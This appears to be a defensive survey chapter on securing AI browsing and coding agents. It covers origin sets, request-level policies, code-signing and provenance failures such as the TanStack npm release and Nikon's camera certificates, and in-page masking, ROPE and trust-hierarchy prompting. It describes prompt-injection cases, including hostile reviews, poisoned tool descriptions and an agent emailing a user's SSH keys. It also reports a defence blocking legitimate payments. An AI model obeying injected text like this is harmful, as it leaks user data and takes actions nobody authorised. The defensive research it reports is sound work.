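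Google's requests for consent, on the other hand, seem to have become broader. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the user must review a plan before the task starts. Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event, and it may hand over to the user for payments, new accounts and terms of service. But the user approves a plan rather than a list of sites, and the page warns that Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them.

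The same page says that Gemini restricts itself to relevant sites but doesn't explain how. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google article from August, Berschadski (2026) says the company is "extending" Chrome's isolation to limit agents in this way. The article doesn't mention a separate read-only list, and Google does not seem to have announced that it is using one.

### When a relevant site carries hostile text

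Even the full design would leave the review and the checkout on the same writable origin. The agent could follow an instruction in a review to post a warning without adding any site to the list. The critic might reject the post because the user only wanted a kettle, and Chrome should prompt the user before submitting the form. False claims in a review about a rival kettle would be harder to stop, because choosing between kettles is part of the task.

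Data can also leak between two relevant sites. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a receipt in the webmail account and use it to return the kettle. The agent then needs to read the mail and type on the shop's site. If a hostile review causes the agent to include other emails in the return form, the data moves from one permitted origin to another. Wang and colleagues' tests were much like this. The user had asked for work on both pages, so a relevance check would probably have approved both.

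Their own remedy, SOPGuard, instead tracks data by labelling whatever the agent reads with its origin and carrying the labels over to any text the agent writes from it. If the agent is about to type labelled text into a page from a different origin, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user. In BrowserOS, this reduced unauthorised transfers to zero with no significant loss in the agent's usefulness, and increased running time by 2 to 6 percent.

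In the returns example, SOPGuard would interrupt both the legitimate transfer of the receipt and the theft of other emails. The user would have to notice the difference, and Anthropic's test of developers suggests that many people would not. SOPGuard would not flag the review containing a request for a public warning, because the review and the form have the same origin.

### ceLLMate and rules for single actions

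A finer rule could let the agent order a kettle but not post a review on the same shop's site. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a research system that works this way, a Chrome extension that checks the requests the browser sends to websites.

Meng and colleagues chose to regulate requests rather than clicks because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking an agent from navigating directly to a site doesn't work well either. In their early experiments, an agent reached a forbidden site by searching for it and clicking on the result. To place an order or delete a message, the browser must send the site a request, and software can recognise that request whatever the agent clicks.

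The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as viewing the basket or placing an order. They or another trusted party then write policies that allow an action, forbid it or attach a condition, such as a maximum price. A language model selects the sites and the fewest policies that the task needs. It sees only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so web pages can't influence it. The user confirms the selection, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

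The conditions need careful wording, because a policy that allows orders under $50 would also let an agent place two orders of $49 each. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count requests and allow only one order. It also grants no permissions unless the user's request names a site, so "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" would work but "purchase a coffee maker" would not. Chrome's design is more flexible here, because the planner can propose a shop.

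The researchers tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Three leading models each chose exactly the right policies in at least 94 percent of the tasks in every category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in details such as price limits, with accuracy on shopping tasks ranging from 81 to 97 percent. The models sometimes granted more than the task required, which is why the user's confirmation matters.

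To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks, including stealing access tokens and deleting projects, on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The user's task required only reading and writing comments on reported problems, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. In a separate test, ceLLMate increased page load times by 7 to 15 percent, depending on the size of the sitemap. A user would hardly notice this delay because the model takes much longer to respond.

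All 12 attacks required actions that the policy prohibited, so the result shows only that ceLLMate enforces its rules. An agent with permission to comment could still post a secret in a comment. Requests missing from the sitemap can also get through. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that the approach depends on correct policies and creates work for web developers. Meng and colleagues expect developers to accept that work to protect their users, as they already do for content security policies. The kettle shop would have to maintain a list of every action that matters on its site and update it whenever the checkout changes.

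## Signed software, signed media and signed agent tools

Allowlists, OpenAI's address check and Chrome's Agent Origin Sets all depend on where an agent gets its text or sends its data, whereas a signature on a file depends on who produced the file. If the kettle's manufacturer signs the PDF of its manual, an agent that checks the signature will get the same result for a copy on the shop's site as for one a customer posted on a forum, because the signature stays with the file. A website's certificate protects the manual only during the download.

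Signatures could help agents a good deal, because much of what they use comes from hosts that carry work by thousands of unrelated people. For example, every package on the npm registry comes from the same domain, but an agent can use signatures to tell one publisher's packages from another's.

### What a valid signature proves

To sign a file, the publisher hashes it and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one byte of the file has changed. As with websites, a certificate usually ties the key to a name.

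A successful check proves that someone with this key signed these exact bytes, assuming nobody can guess the key or forge a signature without it. Two of eMudhra's eight weak keys were for issuing certificates to software publishers, so an attacker could have signed programs under any company's name. Old kinds of key may also be open to forgery. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026), one of the two weaknesses bypasses older protections on digital signatures.

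Before an agent can conclude that a program is safe to run or a photograph is genuine, it needs four more premises:

1. Identity: the key belongs to the person or company named in the certificate.
2. Control: nobody else could use the key, and the publisher meant to sign this file.
3. Honesty: the publisher isn't trying to deceive or harm anyone.
4. Quality: the publisher hasn't made a serious mistake.

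The signature check tests none of these. A CA is supposed to check identity before it issues the certificate, and the others mostly depend on the publisher.

### Malware with valid signatures

*Certified Malware* (2017), by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, was the first systematic study of malware signed with Windows publishers' certificates. They started with files that had triggered Symantec's antivirus software and filtered them to 153,853 signed samples. They counted a sample as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325. Of these, 136 had malformed signatures, most of which did not match the file. The other 189 were properly signed, using 111 different certificates.

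Kim and colleagues then tried to work out how the attackers had obtained each certificate. They judged that 72 were compromised, mainly because the same certificates had also signed harmless programs. In another 22 cases, someone had apparently impersonated a real company to get a certificate from a CA. One victim was a South Korean delivery firm that probably had no software to sign. Five certificates belonged to shell companies, and three belonged to developers whose infected computers had added malicious code to their programs before signing. The remaining nine cases were unexplained.

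The classification involved some guesswork, but publishers' replies support it. The researchers contacted 23 publishers, and the eight that replied all confirmed that they had used the certificates for their own programs. Five hadn't known about the abuse. One said that every developer in the company could access the machines that held the signing keys.

Certificates for programs are harder to withdraw than certificates for websites. A publisher can have an outside service timestamp a signature to prove it was made before the certificate expired. Windows then accepts the signature indefinitely so that old programs keep working, but this also keeps signatures on malware valid. All 111 certificates had expired by the time of the study, but 109 of the malware samples still had valid signatures.

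Only 27 of the certificates had been revoked. When a CA revokes a certificate, it must choose the date from which the revocation applies, because signatures with earlier timestamps stay valid. If the date is too early, legitimate programs stop working. For seven of the certificates, the CA chose too late a date, and the malware's signatures stayed valid. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 follow-up by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found that some computers also kept trusting revoked certificates because they hadn't received the revocation information.

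Code signing abuse has continued. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3,216,113 signed malicious files, including adware and other unwanted programs. About 82 percent of the files that were clearly malware had invalid signatures, which software that checks signatures properly would have detected. But another 228,206 malware files were signed with certificates from publicly trusted CAs. CAs had revoked only 17.56 percent of the certificates used to sign malware.

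It is hard to say whether the causes have changed since 2017, because Zhao and colleagues identified the cause for only 602 of the 23,252 abused certificates from public CAs. Stolen keys accounted for 284 of the 602, stolen identities for 193 and invented identities for 125. Neither study shows how likely a signed program is to be malicious, because both started with files that security software had already flagged.

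Blocking a dishonest signer by name doesn't work very well either. Zhao and colleagues found groups of certificates that the same people had obtained under identical or slightly altered names, and 315 cases in which malware evaded revocation this way. Attackers can also buy certificates from underground sellers instead of dealing with a CA themselves. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied four leading sellers in *Issued for Abuse*.

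### Sigstore and package provenance

Software publishers had no equivalent of the Certificate Transparency logs, so Kim and colleagues proposed a public log of signed programs. Sigstore, a free signing service that many open-source projects now use, provides something similar. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer, or an automated build service, proves its identity with a temporary token from a provider such as GitHub.
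2. Sigstore's own CA issues a certificate for that identity, which expires within minutes.
3. The developer or build service signs the software and discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public append-only log, built on the same principle as the certificate logs.

There is no long-lived key for an attacker to steal, and publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

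npm uses Sigstore for package provenance, a signed statement of which build service produced a package and from which source code. An attacker who steals a publisher's password can upload a bad release but shouldn't be able to produce a matching statement. This would have helped with Axios, a popular package that attackers compromised earlier in 2026. According to AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance*, the attackers uploaded the bad versions by hand and those versions had no provenance, whereas genuine Axios releases did.

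### The TanStack releases of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. All the releases had valid provenance that named TanStack's real source code and release process. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes them as the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance under SLSA, a common provenance standard.

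SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, explains that the attackers got their own code into TanStack's automated build system and waited for the genuine release process to run. Their code then took the temporary token that the process used to identify itself, and published the packages with it. The statements were not forged, and they correctly recorded where the packages came from. But TanStack hadn't meant to release the packages, so the premise of control failed.

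Several reports said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA replied that npm's provenance only reaches Level 2. At that level, an outsider can't produce a valid statement for source code they don't control, but one build may still interfere with another. Level 3 requires the build service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing credentials out of their reach. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument seems right, since the attack depended on one build affecting another and on a build being able to reach the signing credentials.

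Even Level 3 doesn't cover the unsafe setting that first let the attackers' code run, and it can't ensure that the source code is harmless. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build process that someone else maintains, so, according to SLSA, they have to trust that maintainer instead.

The entries in Sigstore's log looked normal. The best clue was that both build runs that published the packages had failed because TanStack's own tests had found a problem. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. According to InfoQ (2026), TanStack instead heard about the attack from outside researchers. It has since removed the unsafe settings, cleared the stored files that the attackers had contaminated and tightened its release process.

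A coding agent told to install only packages with valid provenance from the expected source would have accepted all 84 releases. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would have been safer, because other people would have had time to find the problem. OpenAI was introducing such a delay when the attack infected two employees' computers, but those computers didn't have it yet.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers reached source code repositories that contained the company's signing certificates for its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them. It waited until 12 June, a month after the attack, to revoke the old Mac certificate completely, because revoking it might have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine apps. In the meantime,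 it relied on notarisation, Apple's process for scanning and approving apps. macOS by default blocks apps that are not notarised, and OpenAI had arranged for Apple to refuse to notarise new apps signed with the old certificate. OpenAI could accept the delay because of this second check, which a signature alone would not have provided.

### Nikon's camera certificates

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching signed records of origin, often called content credentials, to photographs, videos and other media. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes how a camera signs a photograph at capture, after which compatible software can add a record of each edit. An agent that gathers news pictures could use these records to tell camera photographs from AI-generated images, even after the pictures have passed through several websites.

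Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, using certificates that owners obtained through Nikon's cloud service. Nine days later it suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. He first got it to sign a photograph from a camera that had no certificate, and later an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

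The signature on the pug image was mathematically valid, and nobody had stolen the key. As with TanStack, the attacker got a trusted machine to sign something it shouldn't have. Nikon and everyone who relied on its signatures had assumed that the camera would sign only what its sensor had captured.

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service, so photographers who had done nothing wrong could no longer use their credentials to prove a picture's origin. The pug picture could still pass, because the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to, much like the command-line programs that kept accepting eMudhra's intermediate certificates. Horshack, who thought Nikon had done everything it could, asked the developers of one such tool to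 make the check automatic.

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported on 25 August 2026 that the service was still off, almost a year after the suspension.

In May, Canon (2026) launched a system for news organisations that adds trusted timestamps. If someone steals a camera's key, timestamps can separate the photographs signed before the theft from those signed after it. They would not have helped with the Nikon photographs, because the flaw was there from the first day. Sony offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. That makes one kind of fake harder, but people can still stage a scene or put a false caption under a genuine photograph on a website.

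### postmark-mcp and the registries

Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs. Many of these programs come from npm and similar registries, and the people who install them may not know who wrote them.

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark published postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the service. In September the security firm Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked as promised, and that the next one added a hidden recipient to every email. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. The developer deleted it from npm, but that did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

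In this case, the assumption that the publisher was honest was wrong. The person who published the harmful version had also published the 15 good ones, so a signature would have been valid on all of them. Signing might even have made things worse, since some software automatically installs an update if it has the same signer as the previous version.

Registries can do more to prevent impersonation than to prevent a tool's behaviour from changing. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, ties each tool's name to a GitHub account or a domain. To publish under Postmark's domain, a developer must prove control of that domain. This would help a user who wanted Postmark's own tool and checked the name. But the registry doesn't guarantee that the code is safe, and the code is usually hosted in another registry such as npm. Registries of skills, which are packaged instructions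 and scripts for agents, have sometimes had looser requirements. In early 2026 ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish. It began scanning skills for malware after a wave of malicious uploads.

Users can protect themselves from a bad update by staying on a reviewed version, but they also miss fixes. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes a database tool for agents that had been downloaded more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. It still contained a flaw that had been public for over a year, and Docker removed it only after Park's company, TrendAI, reported it in January 2026. Nobody has suggested that its publisher was dishonest. A developer who freezes a tool's version therefore needs to follow its security notices and review each update before accepting it.

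### TRUSTDESC: describing a tool from its code

A model normally chooses a tool by reading the publisher's description, without seeing the code. A dishonest publisher can hide instructions in that description or exaggerate. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tools that look up programming documentation. One tool's description promises the "highest quality" results and urges models to use it for any coding question, and a model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other.

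TRUSTDESC discards the publisher's description and writes a new one in three stages:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually run and removes the rest, so that unused features don't end up in the description.
2. It deletes the programmers' comments, shortens long names and filters out words of praise. A language model then describes what is left.
3. It turns the model's claims into small tasks, runs the tool on them and corrects or removes the claims that prove false.

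In its last stage, TRUSTDESC corrected a mistake in the description of a spreadsheet tool. The model had written that the tool would add an equals sign to the start of a formula if it was missing. When TRUSTDESC tried a formula without the sign, the tool returned an error, so the final description said that the user must include it.

Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools on 208 tasks. An agent completed 175 tasks (84.1 percent) with the publishers' descriptions and an average of 182.5 (87.7 percent) with descriptions generated by four different models. They report a relative improvement of 4.3 percent, which is 3.6 percentage points. Half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have slightly favoured those descriptions. But in each comparison, at most two tasks succeeded only with the publisher's version, so replacing the descriptions seems to reduce usefulness very little.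 With Gemini 3 Flash, it costs about 1.3 cents and takes about 26 seconds per tool.

Part of the gain probably came from how poor the original descriptions were. Seven of the 52 tools had no explanation of the inputs they needed, and 19 others had only minimal descriptions. One new description also included a safety rule that the publisher hadn't mentioned, that the spreadsheet tool blocks certain risky formulas. Before the rule was added, the agent used a different tool to write a formula that had been blocked. Afterward, it could decline the task at the start.

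There is less evidence on security. Ye and colleagues applied TRUSTDESC to seven publicly known examples of poisoned descriptions, and none of the harmful wording survived. They compared the texts but did not measure whether agents behaved better. In another test, a model acting as the attacker spent 15 rounds renaming parts of a tool's code to make the tool sound more attractive. The agent then chose between the altered tool and an otherwise identical original. An unbiased agent would pick each about half the time. This agent picked the altered tool in 44.7 to 67.4 percent of cases, depending on the round. The researchers emphasise that the rate did not rise over time, but the highest rate matters more because an attacker could publish the most successful version. With only 12 tools in the test, some of that peak may have been chance.

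TRUSTDESC needs the source code and assumes that the code isn't malicious, so it isn't meant for tools like postmark-mcp. Ye and colleagues leave those to malware scanners. A scanner might well miss such a case, because copying an email to a second person is normal for an email program. An accurate description of the new version could have revealed the extra recipient, but only if the user had generated it after the update and somebody had read it.

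### Who chooses the accepted signers

Each of these systems depends on somebody's list of whom to trust, as browsers depend on root stores. In 2017 Windows came with 28 root certificates for signed programs, from 14 CAs, and any of those CAs could certify any publisher.

| System | Who decides which signers to accept | What the signature or listing names |
|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | Microsoft, through the CAs it accepts | A person or company that a CA has checked |
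| Mac apps | Apple, which also notarises each app | A developer registered with Apple |
| npm provenance | Sigstore runs the CA, and the user decides which source to expect | A source repository and a build process |
| C2PA media | The coalition publishes a list, and the makers of checking tools decide whether to use it | The maker or owner of a camera or program |
| MCP Registry | The registry's operators | A GitHub account or a domain, with no signature required on the tool |

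npm leaves the most decisions to its users. It accepts packages without provenance, as the Axios case showed, so an agent's developer has to write a rule that rejects them. The developer also has to specify which repository each package should come from. Otherwise, an attacker's package with accurate provenance from the attacker's own repository would pass.

### Signer and domain, question by question

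A domain's certificate shows that the agent has reached the manufacturer's site, which a signature on a manual can't do. A signed manual can come from anywhere, and this is often useful because the agent can safely use a copy from the shop. But someone who controls the connection can supply an out-of-date manual or program that the manufacturer really did sign, so the agent still needs a way to find out which version is current.

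Signatures are much more useful for showing who wrote something. They can distinguish the manufacturer's manual from a customer's review on the same page, which a domain can't do. But the named signer may be a camera or a build service, not a person who approved the content. Most text on the web is also unsigned, so an agent that refused all unsigned text could read hardly any reviews.

Knowing the signer or the domain doesn't establish that content is accurate. A signature does make it easier to track one publisher's record separately from those of others on the same site. postmark-mcp had a good record only for its first 15 versions, so a good record justifies some confidence in a publisher, but not installing updates without reading them.

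How much power a signer gets depends on the type of file. If the signed manual tells AI assistants to register the kettle online, the signature shows that the instruction came from the manufacturer, but the user still hasn't asked for it. Once an agent installs and runs a signed program, however, the publisher's code can do whatever the agent's account allows, without the model having to agree to it. A developer who lets an agent install anything from an approved signer therefore gives that signer much more power than a developer who only lets the agent read the signer's documents.

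A signature doesn't limit where a program sends data. A list of approved domains can block a tool from contacting a server that isn't on the list, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent hidden copies of emails through Postmark, the one service the tool had to reach. To catch those copies, a developer using the tool would have needed to check each email's recipients outside the tool's own code.

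## Experiments that assign trust within a page or a request

A kettle shop's product description and a stranger's review share a page, a domain and a certificate, and Chrome's Agent Origin Sets would also treat them alike. In 2026, three research teams published ways to tell such texts apart. Untrusted Content Masking hides the parts of a page that outsiders can write. ROPE lets the agent read everything but checks where the important values in each action came from. Trust-hierarchy prompting gives the model a ranking of its sources and relies on the model to apply it.

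### Hiding what strangers can write

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, count text as untrusted if the site's owner can't vouch for it, whether a customer typed it or the owner brought it in from elsewhere. Their method depends on how web pages are built. A browser turns a page's code into a tree of elements, and a review usually sits in a different kind of element from a menu or a price. Software can therefore find the reviews without reading them. On the kettle page, it would work like this:

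1. The shop marks every element that can contain outsiders' text.
2. Before the agent sees the page, a script hides those elements and leaves a labelled placeholder for each, such as "review 3". The menus, the price and the shop's own description stay visible.
3. If the agent needs something from a review, it names the placeholder, asks a question and specifies the type of answer. This can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a short list.
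4. A second model, which has no other role, reads that one review and answers.
5. Ordinary software passes the answer to the agent only if it has the requested type.

The agent could ask whether the reviewer reports a broken handle and receive a "yes". The reviewer's plea to post a public warning could not reach the agent, because no permitted answer can contain it.

Marking a site by hand takes little work. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules each for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. For sites whose owners don't write rules, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work them out from the page's structure, after removing all the page's text so that a hostile review could not influence its own label. The model missed none of the kinds of element that the researchers had marked on Reddit, about 7 percent on Booking.com and about 10 percent on GitLab. It also hid some harmless elements on all three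 sites.

The researchers tested the defence on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 by planting instructions in GitLab issues, which are reports of problems with a program. The 12 attacks had goals such as deleting a project. Without a defence, 17 percent of the attacks succeeded. A prompt that warned the model about injections reduced this to 8 percent, and masking reduced it to zero. With masking, the agent completed every harmless task, whether or not the page contained an attack.

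With so few attacks, 17 percent is only about two successes, so the test is weak evidence of how vulnerable an undefended agent is. The zero follows mainly from the design, as it did for the allowlist in the *Silent Egress* experiment. Here, the agent can't obey the attack because the text never reaches it. Leaving the element with the attack visible, as a labelling mistake might, was more informative. The success rate rose to 6 percent, about as high as with the warning prompt.

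The larger tests measured only usefulness and contained no attacks. On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, including the half that required hidden text. Masking multiplied the typical cost of a task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the type of task. About 15 percent of tasks cost less with masking, apparently because the agent had less clutter to process.

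Masking caused more trouble on a working copy of GitLab, where the researchers tried 41 kinds of task. Agents gave up on four kinds because the answer was free text, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. When the researchers let the second model return text that the user had approved, the agents did as well as undefended ones. This makes the user the last defence, and Anthropic's test of developers suggests that this defence is weak.

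Some sites consist mostly of text written by outsiders. On Booking.com, for example, the mask covers the names, descriptions and photographs of hotels because the hotels supply them. An agent could still ask whether each hotel has a pool, but it would struggle to explain why a traveller might prefer one hotel to another.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the site owner is honest, every element is labelled correctly and no bug lets outsiders' text escape from its element. Nikolić and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume an honest owner because half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. They suggest using masking on an allowlist of trusted domains and weaker defences elsewhere. This still requires a domain list, but a site can be on it without every word there being safe, as long as its owner won't attack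 the agent.

Even that may be too generous, because site operators had written most of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main crawl. Masking would leave those instructions visible, since they are the operators' own text.

The guarantee also covers only instructions, so the second model can still give a false answer of the right type. For example, an agent asked to invite a colleague to a project can't read the project names, so it goes down the masked list and asks the second model whether each one is the right project. A hostile project name might trick that model into answering yes, and the agent would then invite the colleague to the wrong project. The researchers found this weakness by assuming that an attacker could control the answers completely. They suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering.

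Reviews are somewhat safer because the second model reads each one separately. An attacker can make one review misleading but can't use it to change how the model reads the others, so they would need to write a large share of the reviews to change the overall result.

### Checking where each value came from

Masking treats a given piece of text the same way for everyone who visits the page. But a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email has given Alice some authority that she would not otherwise have. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, designed a defence that takes this into account. It works in four steps:

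1. Once for each set of tools, the developer lists every tool that can change something or send data, and the values that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each value gets a default rule about where it may come from.
2. At the start of a task, a model called the router reads the user's request and trusted facts such as the user's contacts, but nothing from outside. It identifies the sources that the user named and adjusts the rules where the request calls for it.
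3. While the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from, using evidence such as an email's verified sender. An unsigned web page counts as a single untrusted block.
4. Before a listed tool runs, the software checks that each value with a source rule appears in full in an accepted source. This can be the user's request, a sender the user named or the user's own records. If a value fails, the software blocks the action.

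In one test, the user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had linked to in an email and send her a summary. ROPE accepted the link and Lily's address because they came from sources the user had named. An email that falsely claimed to be from Lily would have had a different verified sender.

Two earlier defences failed the same task. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan made from the request, guessed an address for Lily, then rejected her real one. PFI, which hides outside text from the planning model much as masking does, sent the summary to the user instead of to Lily. Hiding text can itself cause a leak if the agent guesses at what it can't see. In another task, PFI's agent invented an address for a colleague and emailed the user's SSH keys to it.

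The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks involving code, shopping and daily errands. Ma and colleagues combined the tasks with injections to make 560 attack cases.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed without ROPE | With ROPE | Attacks that succeeded without ROPE | With ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
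| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that ROPE keeps up to 84 percent of an undefended agent's completed tasks, but that figure is for GPT-4o, and Gemini kept only 59 percent. Under attack, completion with ROPE ranged from 17.2 percent for Gemini to 38.1 percent for Qwen. All four models are old and struggled with the benchmark even without a defence, so it is unclear how many tasks a current agent would lose. On AgentDojo, an easier benchmark, ROPE lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate less, from 65.8 percent to about 59 percent, and cut attack success from 59.6 to 3.7 percent.

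The researchers used a program to rewrite each AgentDyn injection repeatedly against the running defence. Attacks against ROPE still succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time on each of the three models tested, while the success rate against DRIFT rose from 7.1 to 28.5 percent on Qwen. Rewording helps little against ROPE because ROPE checks whether a value appears in trusted text and ignores how the untrusted text is worded. An attacker can still influence which actions the agent attempts, but Ma and colleagues prove that no rewording can make ROPE accept a given value, assuming the platform's records of who wrote what are accurate.

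### When the user delegates the choice

Across both benchmarks and all the models, 51 of the original attacks got past ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. ROPE checks only actions, so it had nothing to block. In another 21, the agent sent harmful text to an acceptable recipient. For instance, one user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and text in the article got the agent to send her a phishing link as well. ROPE had correctly approved Alice's address but could not judge the message.

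Only seven attacks succeeded because the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write. The real and false values then come from the same source, so checking the origin can't tell them apart.

The number is low partly because ROPE often refuses to act in this situation, which also makes it fail far more harmless tasks. In the runs without attacks, 96 failed tasks included a refusal by ROPE, and in 83 of them the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. One user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it as the bill instructed. The account number was only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, as it would have if the bill were forged. The user could have put the account number in the request, but having to do that makes the agent less useful.

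The kettle order would probably have the same problem. In the shopping tests, the default checkout rule accepts only products from the user's request or past orders. The agent could reorder the user's old kettle, but to buy "a decent kettle" it would have to choose one based on the shop's pages, so the router would have to relax the rule.

The quality of the router therefore matters a good deal. Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the main tests, relaxed two rules across the 60 AgentDyn tasks. Gemini 3 Flash relaxed 67, and attack success against the GPT-4o-mini agent rose to 5.8 percent. When Ma and colleagues stopped routers from relaxing any rule, no attack on that agent succeeded. Under that restriction, the agent completed as many tasks as before with Opus as the router, but only 15 to 18 percent with the cheaper routers.

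### Giving the model a ranking of sources

Trust-hierarchy prompting is much easier to add to an existing agent than ROPE, because it relies on the model for the final check instead of ordinary software. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested the prompting in *Beyond Instruction Override* on attacks that don't need to look like instructions.

They count outside text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In one of their cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The refund authorised in the marketplace's order record is $899.99, but the figure in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99. The buyer might demand the larger sum, invent a rule about repair costs or misstate the total. If the agent relies on any of this, it overpays while still doing the task it was given.

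Under this definition, a false statement isn't always an injection. If the user only wants to know why the buyer is asking for a refund, the buyer is the right source, so a lie about the reason is misinformation. The agent would need independent evidence to detect it.

The benchmark has 90 cases set in a simulated office, an open-source software project and a marketplace. In each case, the request either settles the disputed decision or identifies the record or procedure that settles it. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,433 attacks against each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

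The experiments tried two versions of the ranking, both placed in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The generic version ranks system configuration above the user's request, and the request above anything a tool returns. It also advises the model to consider where information came from. The environment-specific version describes the agent's job and ranks the sources the agent will encounter. In the marketplace, for example, the platform's policies outrank buyers' and sellers' claims about how to settle a dispute, because both sides have money at stake.

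| Addition to the prompt | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Generic ranking | 12.8% | 99.6% | 88.2% |
| User's request repeated after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| Environment-specific ranking | 8.9% | 99.3% | 91.6% |

These are averages over the five models. The generic ranking did worse than repeating the user's request, perhaps because it gives little help when the order record conflicts with the buyer's evidence. Both reach the agent as tool results, so they have the same rank in the generic version, while the specific version puts one above the other.

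A model may still fail to apply the ranking. With the specific version, attack success fell from 11.1 to 2.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 23.2 to 17.1 percent for DeepSeek. False statements about current facts, such as a wrong refund total, still worked 11.6 percent of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their benchmark may make the method look better than it is, and they exclude these results from their main comparison. Both prompts state the principles the researchers used to build the cases, and the specific version also names the sources that determine the right answer. A developer writing a prompt for a real marketplace would have to anticipate which sources will conflict. Real users will also often not say which record should decide the matter.

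The undefended agents had no system prompt, so part of the improvement could have come from adding one. That effect is probably small, because spotlighting, a defence that marks tool results as outside text, also added a system prompt and reduced attack success only to 15.6 percent.

### Whether models weigh reputation by themselves

A model without such a ranking has to rely on what it already knows about its sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading claims from different sources. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes the earlier paper's benchmark as pairing altered answers with real news outlets that outside raters had scored for reliability.

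An outlet's reliability hardly affected how far the models changed their answers. The correlation was 0.03, where zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the outlet's popularity, it was 0.07. Both are so low that the difference probably matters little in practice. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at weighing the source.

The models' own ratings of the outlets partly matched the outside ratings, with a correlation of 0.41. Their changes of answer followed their own ratings (correlation 0.46) much more closely than the outside ones (0.089). The changes seem to have depended partly on how the models rated each outlet, and those ratings were often wrong.

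Giving the model better ratings might help, but *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* points out that any single score is limited because a source's credibility depends on the claim. For example, a kettle's manufacturer is a good source for its wattage but a poor one for whether it is the best kettle to buy.

### Shared limits and different tests

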